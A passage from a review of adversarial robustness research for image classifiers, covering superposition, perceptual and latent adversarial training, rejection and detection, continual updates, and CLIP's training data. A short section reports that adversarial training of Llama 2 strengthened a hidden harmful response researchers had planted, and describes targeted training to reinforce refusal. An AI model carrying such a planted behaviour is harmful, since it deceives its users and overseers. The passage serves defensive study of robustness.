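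The accuracies under attack weaken the claim that these overlaps cause the vulnerability. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points and fell from 20% to 15% as a share of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably interpret these results as evidence that a lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. The results also show that removing most of the overlap between class directions did not make the network robust. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, could still be responsible.

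Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition "*suffices* for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is *necessary*". The toy networks support this. The experiments on photographs show that overlaps can shape an attack's side effects, but not how much of the vulnerability the overlaps cause.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Adversarial training may reduce superposition by dropping the features that an attacker can easily change. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, as in Gorton and Lewis's experiments. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features labelled "robust" by 6.0 and those of the other 70, labelled "non-robust", by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if the length of its direction fell below 0.01.

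The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features labelled non-robust, at all four levels of rarity tested. This support for the idea is weaker than it looks, because the attack was very large compared with the weak features. Its L2 budget was 10% of the average length of an input, which can be calculated from how Elimadi generated the data.

Each feature starts as a random number between 0 and 1, and the program sets it to zero unless it exceeds a threshold *S*. With *S* = 0.90:

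1. Each feature is active 10% of the time, with a value between 0.90 and 1, so about 3 of the 30 strong features are active in a typical input.
2. After scaling, an active strong feature has a value of about 6.0 × 0.95 = 5.7.
3. Three of these give an input length of about √3 × 5.7 = 9.9. Averaging over inputs with more or fewer active features lowers this to about 9.4. The weak features add almost nothing.
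4. The attack budget is 10% of that, or 0.94.
5. The largest possible value of a weak feature is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the budget is 4.7 times as large.

With *S* = 0.78, more features are active, the average input length is about 13.5, and the budget of 1.35 is 6.8 times the largest weak feature. The attacker could even erase all the weak features in a typical input at once. With *S* = 0.90, about seven weak features are active, and their combined length is √7 × 0.19 = 0.5, roughly half the budget. But the budget is only about a sixth of one active strong feature.

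The training loss also favours dropping the weak features. It is a squared error, so a feature 30 times as large matters 30² = 900 times as much. Keeping a weak feature reduces the loss very little on clean inputs and lets the attacker add a much larger error. As expected, adversarial training discarded the weak group and kept the strong one. The labels "non-robust" and "robust" for these groups describe the feature sizes that Elimadi chose.

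The design does not fully explain the result, though. With *S* at 0.88 and 0.90, ordinary training kept all 100 features, so the attack caused the loss of the weak ones. Elimadi also ran a version with equal-sized features, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training at every level of rarity. That experiment is better evidence that adversarial training reduces the number of features, although it cannot show that the dropped features were already non-robust.

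Elimadi reports that the features the network dropped in that version had more harmful interference than those it kept. This finding is doubtful because the formula in the paper compares the 20 hidden dimensions with each other, not the 100 features, and a dropped feature has almost no direction left to measure.

Elimadi's weak features contribute almost nothing to the task, unlike the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, which a network can use to classify real images. A closer test would use features that are fragile individually but valuable together. Dropping 70 features did not end the superposition, because the remaining 30 still had to share 20 dimensions.

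### Removing features and meeting new noise

Removing a feature from a layer also weakens the features that overlap with it. In a layer with 400 features spread evenly over 80 dimensions, erasing 40 bad features with independent directions leaves only 40 dimensions for the other 360. Those 360 features lose about 44% of their squared length on average. The loss would be smaller if the bad features lay close together. Further training can rearrange the remaining features, but it will suit them to the data and attacks it uses. Erasing features to defend against one set of perturbations could therefore disturb features that the network needs under another.

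This is a plausible reason why fixing one weakness might expose another, but none of these superposition studies tested it. They mostly used L2 or L∞ attacks, which designers already train against. None measured how overlap affects accuracy when an attacker optimises, for example, snow or elastic warping.

Evidence on random noise is limited. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, accuracy on both clean and commonly corrupted images rose as the layer widened. Accuracy under corruption stayed between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy at every width. Overlap between the class directions therefore had no visible effect on robustness to these corruptions beyond its effect on clean accuracy.

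Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found that separating features made a network more robust. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, then trained a linear classifier on its features using clean, labelled pictures. They compared this baseline with two versions that separate the features. One passed the features through a sparse autoencoder before classifying them, and the other trained the ResNet-18 with a constraint that makes each neuron respond mostly to a single class. All three versions were 66% to 67% accurate on clean pictures. The two with separated features were more accurate than the baseline on pictures with random noise, Gaussian noise or real-world shifts, none of which appeared in training, and their advantage grew as the noise became stronger.

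Reduced overlap may not be the reason. The autoencoder left the original network, including any superposition in its layers, unchanged and altered only what the final classifier received. It also kept only the largest feature values and set the rest to zero, which could filter out noise even if the original features did not overlap. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary the overlap while keeping the amount of filtering the same.

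## Training against broader or changing sets of perturbations

Most proposed remedies change what a network is trained against rather than its features. Some define a much wider perturbation set, penalise unstable outputs or disturb the network's internal signals. Others allow the network to withhold a prediction, or retrain it when a new attack appears. Each has helped against some attacks not used in training, but accuracy under the worst attack usually stays low, and most reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

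### A perturbation set based on how different images look

Because norm balls leave out many changes that people barely notice, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training against every change too small for people to see. A training program cannot ask a person about each image, so they used a learned distance called LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images:

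1. A classifier processes both images, and the program records the activations, which are the outputs of the neurons, in several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, the program rescales the list of activations to have a length of 1.
3. It divides each layer's values by √(width × height), so that layers with more positions do not dominate.
4. It joins all the values into one long list, φ(x), and measures the distance between the two lists.

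> d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

To check this distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph and an attacked copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths. With activations from AlexNet, an early image classifier, an attack's average distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change. This is good evidence that the distance is useful for comparing kinds of attack, although an average can hide errors on individual pictures.

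Perceptual adversarial training puts the new set into the usual formula:

> min over θ of E [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner search is harder than for a norm ball, because a neural network defines the boundary and no simple clipping step can move an image back inside. The attack instead maximises a misclassification score minus a penalty:

> score(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

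The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with distance outside it. To save time, the program skips the final correction that would bring every image inside the set, so the network sometimes trains on images slightly outside it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks not used in training. Spatial warping moves pixels smoothly, and recolouring remaps the picture's colours. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under all five attacks.

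| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial warping | Recolouring | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Perceptual training more than doubled the accuracy under all five attacks. The gain over L2 training came entirely from warping and recolouring, and the perceptual network did slightly worse on the other three attacks.

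On CIFAR-10, perceptual training also compared well with training on the test attacks themselves. A network trained on the worst of four attacks for each image had 21.4% accuracy under all four and 84.0% clean accuracy. A perceptually trained network reached 27.8% under the four attacks in about a quarter of the training time, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. Another version of perceptual training had 21.9% accuracy under the four attacks, about the same as the first network, and 82.4% clean accuracy.

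In 2022, Dai and colleagues questioned whether these attacks count as unforeseen, because the perceptual attack is stronger than any of them and already covers a large part of their perturbation sets. Laidlaw and colleagues' own measurements support this, since nearly every image vulnerable to the L2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. That overlap explains why the method works, and it lets a designer cover several attacks without listing them. But it also means that the results provide little evidence about attacks outside the set. For example, a defence against invisible changes does not cover a bright sticker on a stop sign, which is easy to see and leaves the correct label unchanged.

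The networks are also far from robust inside the perceptual set. The full version of the perceptual attack reduced accuracy to 2.4% on the ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a distance limit of 1 had only 9.8% accuracy against attacks limited to 0.5. Mądry and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they trained networks with one-step attacks on norm balls. The cause may be similar here, since the perceptual attack used for training is a faster, weaker version of the one used for testing.

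### Penalising changes in the network's output

A designer can also keep a simple perturbation set and train the network to respond less to changes within it. Dai and colleagues based such a method on their split of the error into a sample gap and a threat-model gap. They define the *variation* of a network's features h over a perturbation set N as

> V(h, N) = E [ max over x′, x″ in N(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

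This is the largest difference between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images. The variation limits the threat-model gap between S, the perturbation set used in training, and a larger set T:

> (loss under T) − (loss under S) ≤ C · V(h, T)

The constant C depends on how quickly the loss can change as the features change. The most damaging image in S and the most damaging image in T both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation over T, and the loss can rise at most in proportion to that difference.

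The designer doesn't know T and so cannot measure V(h, T). The method therefore needs a rule s, which Dai and colleagues call an expansion function, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network that training might produce. For a linear network and a ball of twice the radius, the variation exactly doubles, so s(v) = 2v. They proved that a linear rule also exists for linear features when T adds a ball in a different norm, provided the features do not respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. Such a rule does not always exist. If S contains only the clean image, V(h, S) is always zero and gives no information about the variation over T.

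Variation regularisation adds the variation over S to the adversarial training loss:

> worst loss in S + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

The training program searches for x′ and x″ together by projected gradient descent. In the main experiments, h was the network's final class scores. The table gives results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the attacker could also use the attack from training. The last column adds recolouring and larger L∞ and L2 budgets.

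| Trained on | Penalty | Clean | Attack from training | With spatial warping | With all attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty greatly improved robustness to warping without reducing robustness to the attack used in training, but accuracy under all the attacks remained around 12%. Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy under the full perceptual attack on CIFAR-10 from 9.8% to 30.8% and did not lower clean accuracy.

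Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and nobody knows whether an expansion function exists for real networks. They measured variation in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks for each training norm, and a straight line with a fairly small slope covered every case they tried. But those cases all involved L∞ and L2 balls, so the evidence does not extend to fog or snow.

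A later experiment suggests that the benefit is much smaller on ImageNet-UA, a set of eight attacks that includes snow and elastic warping. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) used a similar penalty, which measures how far the attack moves the class scores from those of the clean image. For a network trained on L2 attacks, the penalty raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on both warping and recolouring. On ImageNet-UA, average accuracy rose only from 49.6% to 51.8%, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the attacks.

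Penalising the change in class scores under uniform random noise worked about as well as the adversarial penalty. The noise penalty raised the L2-trained network's accuracy under all 12 attacks together from 0.1% to 6.2%, while the adversarial penalty raised it to 5.9%. The noise penalty also lowered accuracy on the L2 attack by more than 3 points.

### Refusing to answer

A network that can abstain may avoid some errors on perturbations it cannot handle. In selective classification, the network gives each image an uncertainty score, and the system accepts the answer only if the score is below a threshold. This requires less than robust generalisation, because the network has to detect that an image is unusual but need not recognise the object.

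In 2020, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains a network to be less confident on attacked images so that the system can reject them. According to Dai and colleagues, the method is meant to also protect against attacks stronger than the L∞ attacks used in training, including larger perturbations.

Rejection works only if wrong answers tend to come with high uncertainty. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested this for six existing adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. They measured the share of images that a network both answers and gets wrong, averaged over all possible rejection rates. Better robust accuracy did not reliably lower this share. Compared with standard adversarial training, one recent method raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 68.1% to 69.9%,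 but it also raised this share slightly, from 7.9% to 8.0%.

Under AutoAttack, three strong methods could give an answer for only 18% to 26% of images while keeping the risk of error at 5%. Many of the wrong answers were confident, so they passed the confidence threshold.

Sournac and colleagues proposed training the uncertainty score directly. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the other classes give "cat" a probability of 91/100. With no evidence at all, every class gets 1/10 and uncertainty is highest. Training uses an attack to search for the permitted perturbation that changes the evidence most, and the loss penalises that change. Compared with the best earlier method, the share of accepted errors fell from 7.7% to 6.5%,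 and average accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.8%. The method also did better on common corruptions.

Those tests used projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, which search for a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the threshold would search for a wrong answer with high confidence. Sournac and colleagues' main results do not include such an attack, so rejection would probably work less well against an informed attacker than those results suggest.

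The same concern applies to detectors, which are separate programs that try to recognise attacked inputs. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, note that earlier detectors are routinely defeated by attacks designed for them. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. The first is a classifier's feature space, where an attack tends to move the image towards the wrong class. For the second, the detector rounds each pixel value to a prime number, using a secret bit for each pixel to decide whether to round up or down. For example, 38 becomes 37 or 41. A small change to a pixel may leave its rounded value unchanged or make it jump, so an attack usually disturbs the two spaces differently.

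This detector separated clean from attacked images with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 attacks, where guessing gives 50%. The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%. Kaul and colleagues then tested attacks that also tried to reduce the mismatch between the two spaces, using an attacker who knew the method but not the secret bits. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets. This is stronger evidence than most detectors have, but the result depends on keeping the bits secret, and the proofs rest on assumptions about how the network behaves close to each image.

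Another popular randomised defence uses an image generator to clean an input before classifying it. *Auto-ART* describes 2025 work in which its apparent robustness collapsed once testers calculated the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

Even a perfect detector would only partly solve the problem of ordinary noise. Kaul and colleagues include blur and rotation in their list of attacks, and they count a blocked image as a success. Blocking makes sense for a face-recognition system that can ask for another photograph. But a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians in fog, and it couldn't drive if it refused every foggy image.

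### Updating the model after deployment

In 2024, Dai and colleagues argued that designers should stop expecting one fixed model to withstand every future attack and should plan to update it. They called this goal *continual adaptive robustness*. It sets two limits on the error under attack, a looser one, δ_new, and a stricter one, δ_known:

- The error must stay below δ_new while attackers have an attack that the defender does not know about, and for a short grace period Δt after the defender learns of it.
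- At all other times, the error must stay below δ_known.
- Clean error must always stay below a separate limit.

Dai and colleagues assume that the defender learns how the new attack works, for example from a published paper, and can therefore generate training examples of it. They also describe a harder problem in which the defender sees only the attacked inputs that the deployed model receives. Those inputs have no labels, and an attacker could plant misleading inputs to damage the updated model.

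In their 2025 experiments, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a network on L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, then updated it for warping and later for L∞ attacks. Each update used only the newest attack. They measured accuracy before and after each update, and the table gives the results in per cent, with and without the penalty on changes in the class scores.

| Stage | Penalty | L2 | Spatial warping | L∞ |
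| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training, on L2 | No | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 |
| First training, on L2 | Yes | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 |
| Update on warping | No | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 |
| Update on warping | Yes | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 |
| Update on L∞ | No | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 |
| Update on L∞ | Yes | 69.2 | 47.3 | 42.1 |

Without the penalty, an attacker who discovered warping first would have defeated the network on 98% of images until the update arrived. Updates also erased earlier gains, as when accuracy under warping rose to 54.5% and then fell to 11.2% when the network trained on L∞ attacks. The penalty reduced both problems but did not remove them.

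Mixing old attacks into each update also helps. The best combination used the penalty and trained each batch on one known attack, favouring those on which the network was making the most errors. After being updated for a fourth attack, recolouring, this network had 34.9% accuracy under the worst of the four attacks for each image. Training from scratch on the worst of all four reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence of updates, each of which took about three hours. On two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

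A three-hour update is an advantage over retraining for days, but the grace period starts only when the defender learns of the attack, and an attacker has good reason to keep a successful one secret. Until then, protection depends on how well the existing network copes with attacks it was not trained on. *Auto-ART* makes a related criticism, that the experiments draw from a fixed list of attacks and offer no guarantee outside it. The final network also failed on about two thirds of images under attacks that were all included in its training.

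### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation to a layer inside the network instead of to the input. Suppose f is the part of the network before that layer and g is the part after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this objective:

> min over θ of the sum over inputs of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

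Designers perturb activations in training, even though they don't expect a real attacker to edit them, because later layers are thought to represent an input more abstractly. Many different attacks on the input may therefore cause similar disturbances in those layers, and searching there might find a weakness even when the designer has no input that triggers it. The search can also reach activation patterns that no real input produces, which makes the set of perturbations broader but may waste some of the training on cases that never occur.

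Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet with either ordinary or latent adversarial training, then tested it on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection that neither method had used. They varied the perturbation budget and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. All the best trade-offs came from latent training, which improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs; this improvement was 68% larger than the one from ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training made most networks less robust to the 18 attacks than they had been before it.

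That result needs some caution, because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. If they used the 18 attacks to choose, those attacks were not fully held out. The 68% is also a relative figure, so it does not mean that accuracy under attack was high.

The advantage almost disappeared on text. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify whether text described people being injured. They compared perturbing the third of its 24 hidden layers with perturbing the word representations that enter the network. On misleading examples that people had written, the gain in area from perturbing the hidden layer was only 1.1% larger than the gain from perturbing the word representations. The hidden-layer method did better mainly where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced.

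Casper and colleagues also tested text generation with Llama 2, a 2023 chat model with 7 billion parameters. They report that across their three tasks, latent training usually improved robustness to new attacks and performance on clean data compared with ordinary adversarial training. In some configurations, though, both methods strengthened a hidden harmful response that the researchers had planted in the model, even though the training included no examples of it.

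*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of latent adversarial training used in later work on language models, in which the perturbations push the model towards particular harmful behaviours instead of simply raising the loss. The designer no longer has to predict how an attacker will word a request, but must specify in advance which behaviours to prevent. For a chat model, describing unwanted outputs is often easier than describing every input that might produce them.

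A low attack success rate on such a model is still weak evidence that it will resist new attacks. *Auto-ART* cites a case in which a stronger search raised the success rate against a defended language model from 2% to 50%. The defended Go programs also lost to newly trained opponents.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 models on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks, which papers on new defences seldom do. The table gives average clean accuracy in per cent and the average shortfall in percentage points. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

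| Dataset and attack | Best ordinary model | Robust models, average | Shortfall against the best | Shortfall against a similar design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 99.5 | 87.5 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 96.1 | 66.6 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 91.0 | 73.1 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The range of 7.7 to 29.5 points is how much someone would lose by using an adversarially trained model instead of the best ordinary one. It overstates the effect of adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. The last column reduces this problem by comparing models of the same design or, in about half of the comparisons, a related one. With exact matches only, the average shortfall is between 4.0 and 14.0 points. Only two of the 186 models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

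These models are trained against a single norm ball, and training for broader protection often lowers clean accuracy more. On the 100 ImageNet classes, L∞ training lowered clean accuracy by 7 points and perceptual training by 16 or 17. On CIFAR-10, adding the variation penalty to an L∞-trained wide ResNet lowered its clean accuracy further, from 85.9% to 72.7%.

Whether robust training is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The record robust model on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy and probably almost zero robust accuracy. With those figures, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. That threshold would be lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones, and higher if attackers use perturbations that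 the robust model was not trained against.

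## Training on larger and more varied data

Another remedy is to widen the training data, so that fewer test conditions are new to the network. Training on very large image collections has made networks much more robust to new kinds of picture and to random distortions. Researchers disagree about how much of this gain is generalisation, because the collections may already contain the test conditions. For changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches, the best experiment suggests that the collections largely do contain them. Large collections have helped much less against attackers.

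### Effective and relative robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, which makes robustness hard to measure separately from accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

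To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues plotted the standard accuracy of ordinary models against their shifted accuracy. On a suitably stretched scale, the points lie close to a straight line. This line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. If acc₁ is a model's standard accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy, then

> effective robustness of f = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

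If ordinary models with standard accuracies of 80% and 90% score 68% and 79% on the shifted images, the two models in the example have effective robustness of +7 and −3 points.

A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare the model f′ that results from a method with the model f without it:

> relative robustness of f′ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

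A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness, but adversarial training often improves only the first. In one test, models had to classify the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than expected between frames, but ordinary models still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

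### The evidence in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, in which a program alters existing images by adding noise or running an attack. Others were natural shifts, which use unaltered images from a different source. ImageNetV2, for example, contains new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

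Robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for common corruptions and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks.

More varied training data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On new photographs, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and one trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. One trained on 300 million images collected by Google gained 1.1, but another trained on the same images gained nothing.

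The number of images alone did not explain the gains. Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second of the full dataset, which had fewer images but roughly the same mix. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same.

Other methods helped on one natural shift, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. Training on extra data still produced the largest effective robustness, 29.1 points.

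### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI's CLIP brought much larger gains in 2021. It learned from 400 million images and their captions. Training moved each image's features close to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption whose features are closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the test's training set.

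According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. Most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly.

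CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the loss function.

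One test of the effect of captions used 463,622 ImageNet photographs whose original Flickr text had been recovered. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and their text was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs with class labels.

Fang and colleagues also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness almost without language, using 15 million Flickr images. They first trained a network to learn features from the images alone, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under natural shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same images with their full captions. Prompts and loss functions also made little difference, so they concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's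 robustness.

This conclusion fits the experiments well, but a distribution has many properties, and more than one could explain the result. A varied collection might teach a network more general features, or it might just include more images like those in the tests.

### Near-human accuracy on distorted images

Large training sets also helped with the random distortions that networks had failed on in 2018. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve of the sets came from the 2018 experiments, and people again saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

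The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, and training on more images had the largest effect. Several models trained on 14 million to 940 million images came close to human accuracy, and a vision transformer trained on 14 million exceeded it on average. People stayed ahead on five sets that remove or replace an object's surface texture: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

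Adversarial training had the opposite effect. Networks trained more strongly against attacks generally did worse on random distortions, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

A model with near-human accuracy can still misclassify many badly distorted pictures, because people do too. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, measured what share of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept on other test sets. A large CLIP model kept 94% under natural shifts but only 68% under artificial ones such as noise, blur and changes of style. Two other vision-language models kept at least 97% under natural shifts. Of the models they tested on artificial shifts, the best kept 82%.

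### Generalisation or familiar test conditions

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that familiar and unfamiliar data are hard to separate for models trained on huge private collections. They thought CLIP's training data probably included few of their exact distortions, but more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet.

Copies of test images in the training data do not explain CLIP's results. OpenAI's researchers searched the data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the training data could still contain many images of the same kind as the test images, such as thousands of sketches of dogs, without containing any of the test sketches.

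Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed such images and retrained CLIP. They started with about 200 million captioned images from the web and added ImageNet's training images. The main test used ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings:

1. They used the features of an existing CLIP model to measure how similar two images are in content and style.
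2. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They removed every web image that was more similar to the drawing than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

The procedure removed 8.3 million images, leaving training data that was no closer to any test drawing than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

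However, this procedure might remove sketches of dogs that resemble a test drawing of a dog but leave sketches of cats and cars, from which the model could still learn how drawings represent objects. The 2023 paper raised this possibility, and a follow-up by some of the same researchers tested it by removing the whole style from the training data.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 web images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, then used most of them to train a classifier to sort a much larger set of web images. They set a threshold strict enough that about 98% of the images it accepted as photographs were photographs, which gave them 57 million images for training. Some of the test sets also mixed photographs with renditions, so they removed the misplaced images.

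The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. It shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as collages, which could have contributed to its advantage. However, adding only clear renditions restored the accuracy (last row), which largely rules out this explanation.

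Using more photographs did not close the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained only on photographs had about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests. The researchers expect this to hold for larger collections too, but that is an extrapolation from millions of images to the billions in today's collections.

The two experiments are compatible. The first shows that CLIP can recognise a drawing of a dog without having seen very similar drawings, and the second shows that it needs to have seen drawings or other renditions of something. Training on more photographs helped somewhat, by reducing the number of renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy. CLIP therefore generalises well between objects within a familiar style, but much less well to a style it has not seen.

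This evidence is strong for only one change of style. Neither experiment removed all the noisy or foggy pictures from the training data, so they don't explain the good results on those distortions. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also attributes CLIP's robustness to natural shifts partly to overlap between its training and test data. It found that CLIP was not robust to synthetic shifts or attacks.

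Handwritten digits are a clear example of a gap in training data. CLIP reads printed text well but scored only 88% on MNIST, less than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Its developers searched its 400 million training images and found almost none that resembled MNIST digits.

Thin coverage can also matter late in training. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer written questions about pictures. A simple classifier identified dog breeds from LLaVA-1.5's image features with 91.9% accuracy, but the model's written answers were only 19.9% accurate. The researchers suspect this is because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds, but they did not test this by adding examples. In a related model, a larger language component raised written-answer accuracy from 31.0% to 49.4%, so coverage is probably not the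 whole explanation.

The 2026 VLM-RobustBench results do not settle the dispute either, because the study did not control which distortions the models had seen in training.

### Whether scale helps in the worst case

Training on more ordinary pictures does not prepare a network for an attacker who searches for mistakes. DINOv2, for example, did best on unforeseen attacks without adversarial training, but stronger searches reduced its accuracy under an L∞ attack to zero.

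Larger datasets and adversarial training tend to improve different kinds of robustness. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models. Pretraining on more data improved accuracy under natural shifts and common corruptions. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on most of the shifted datasets. The two can also be combined, and adversarial training was faster when it started from a network pretrained on a larger dataset.

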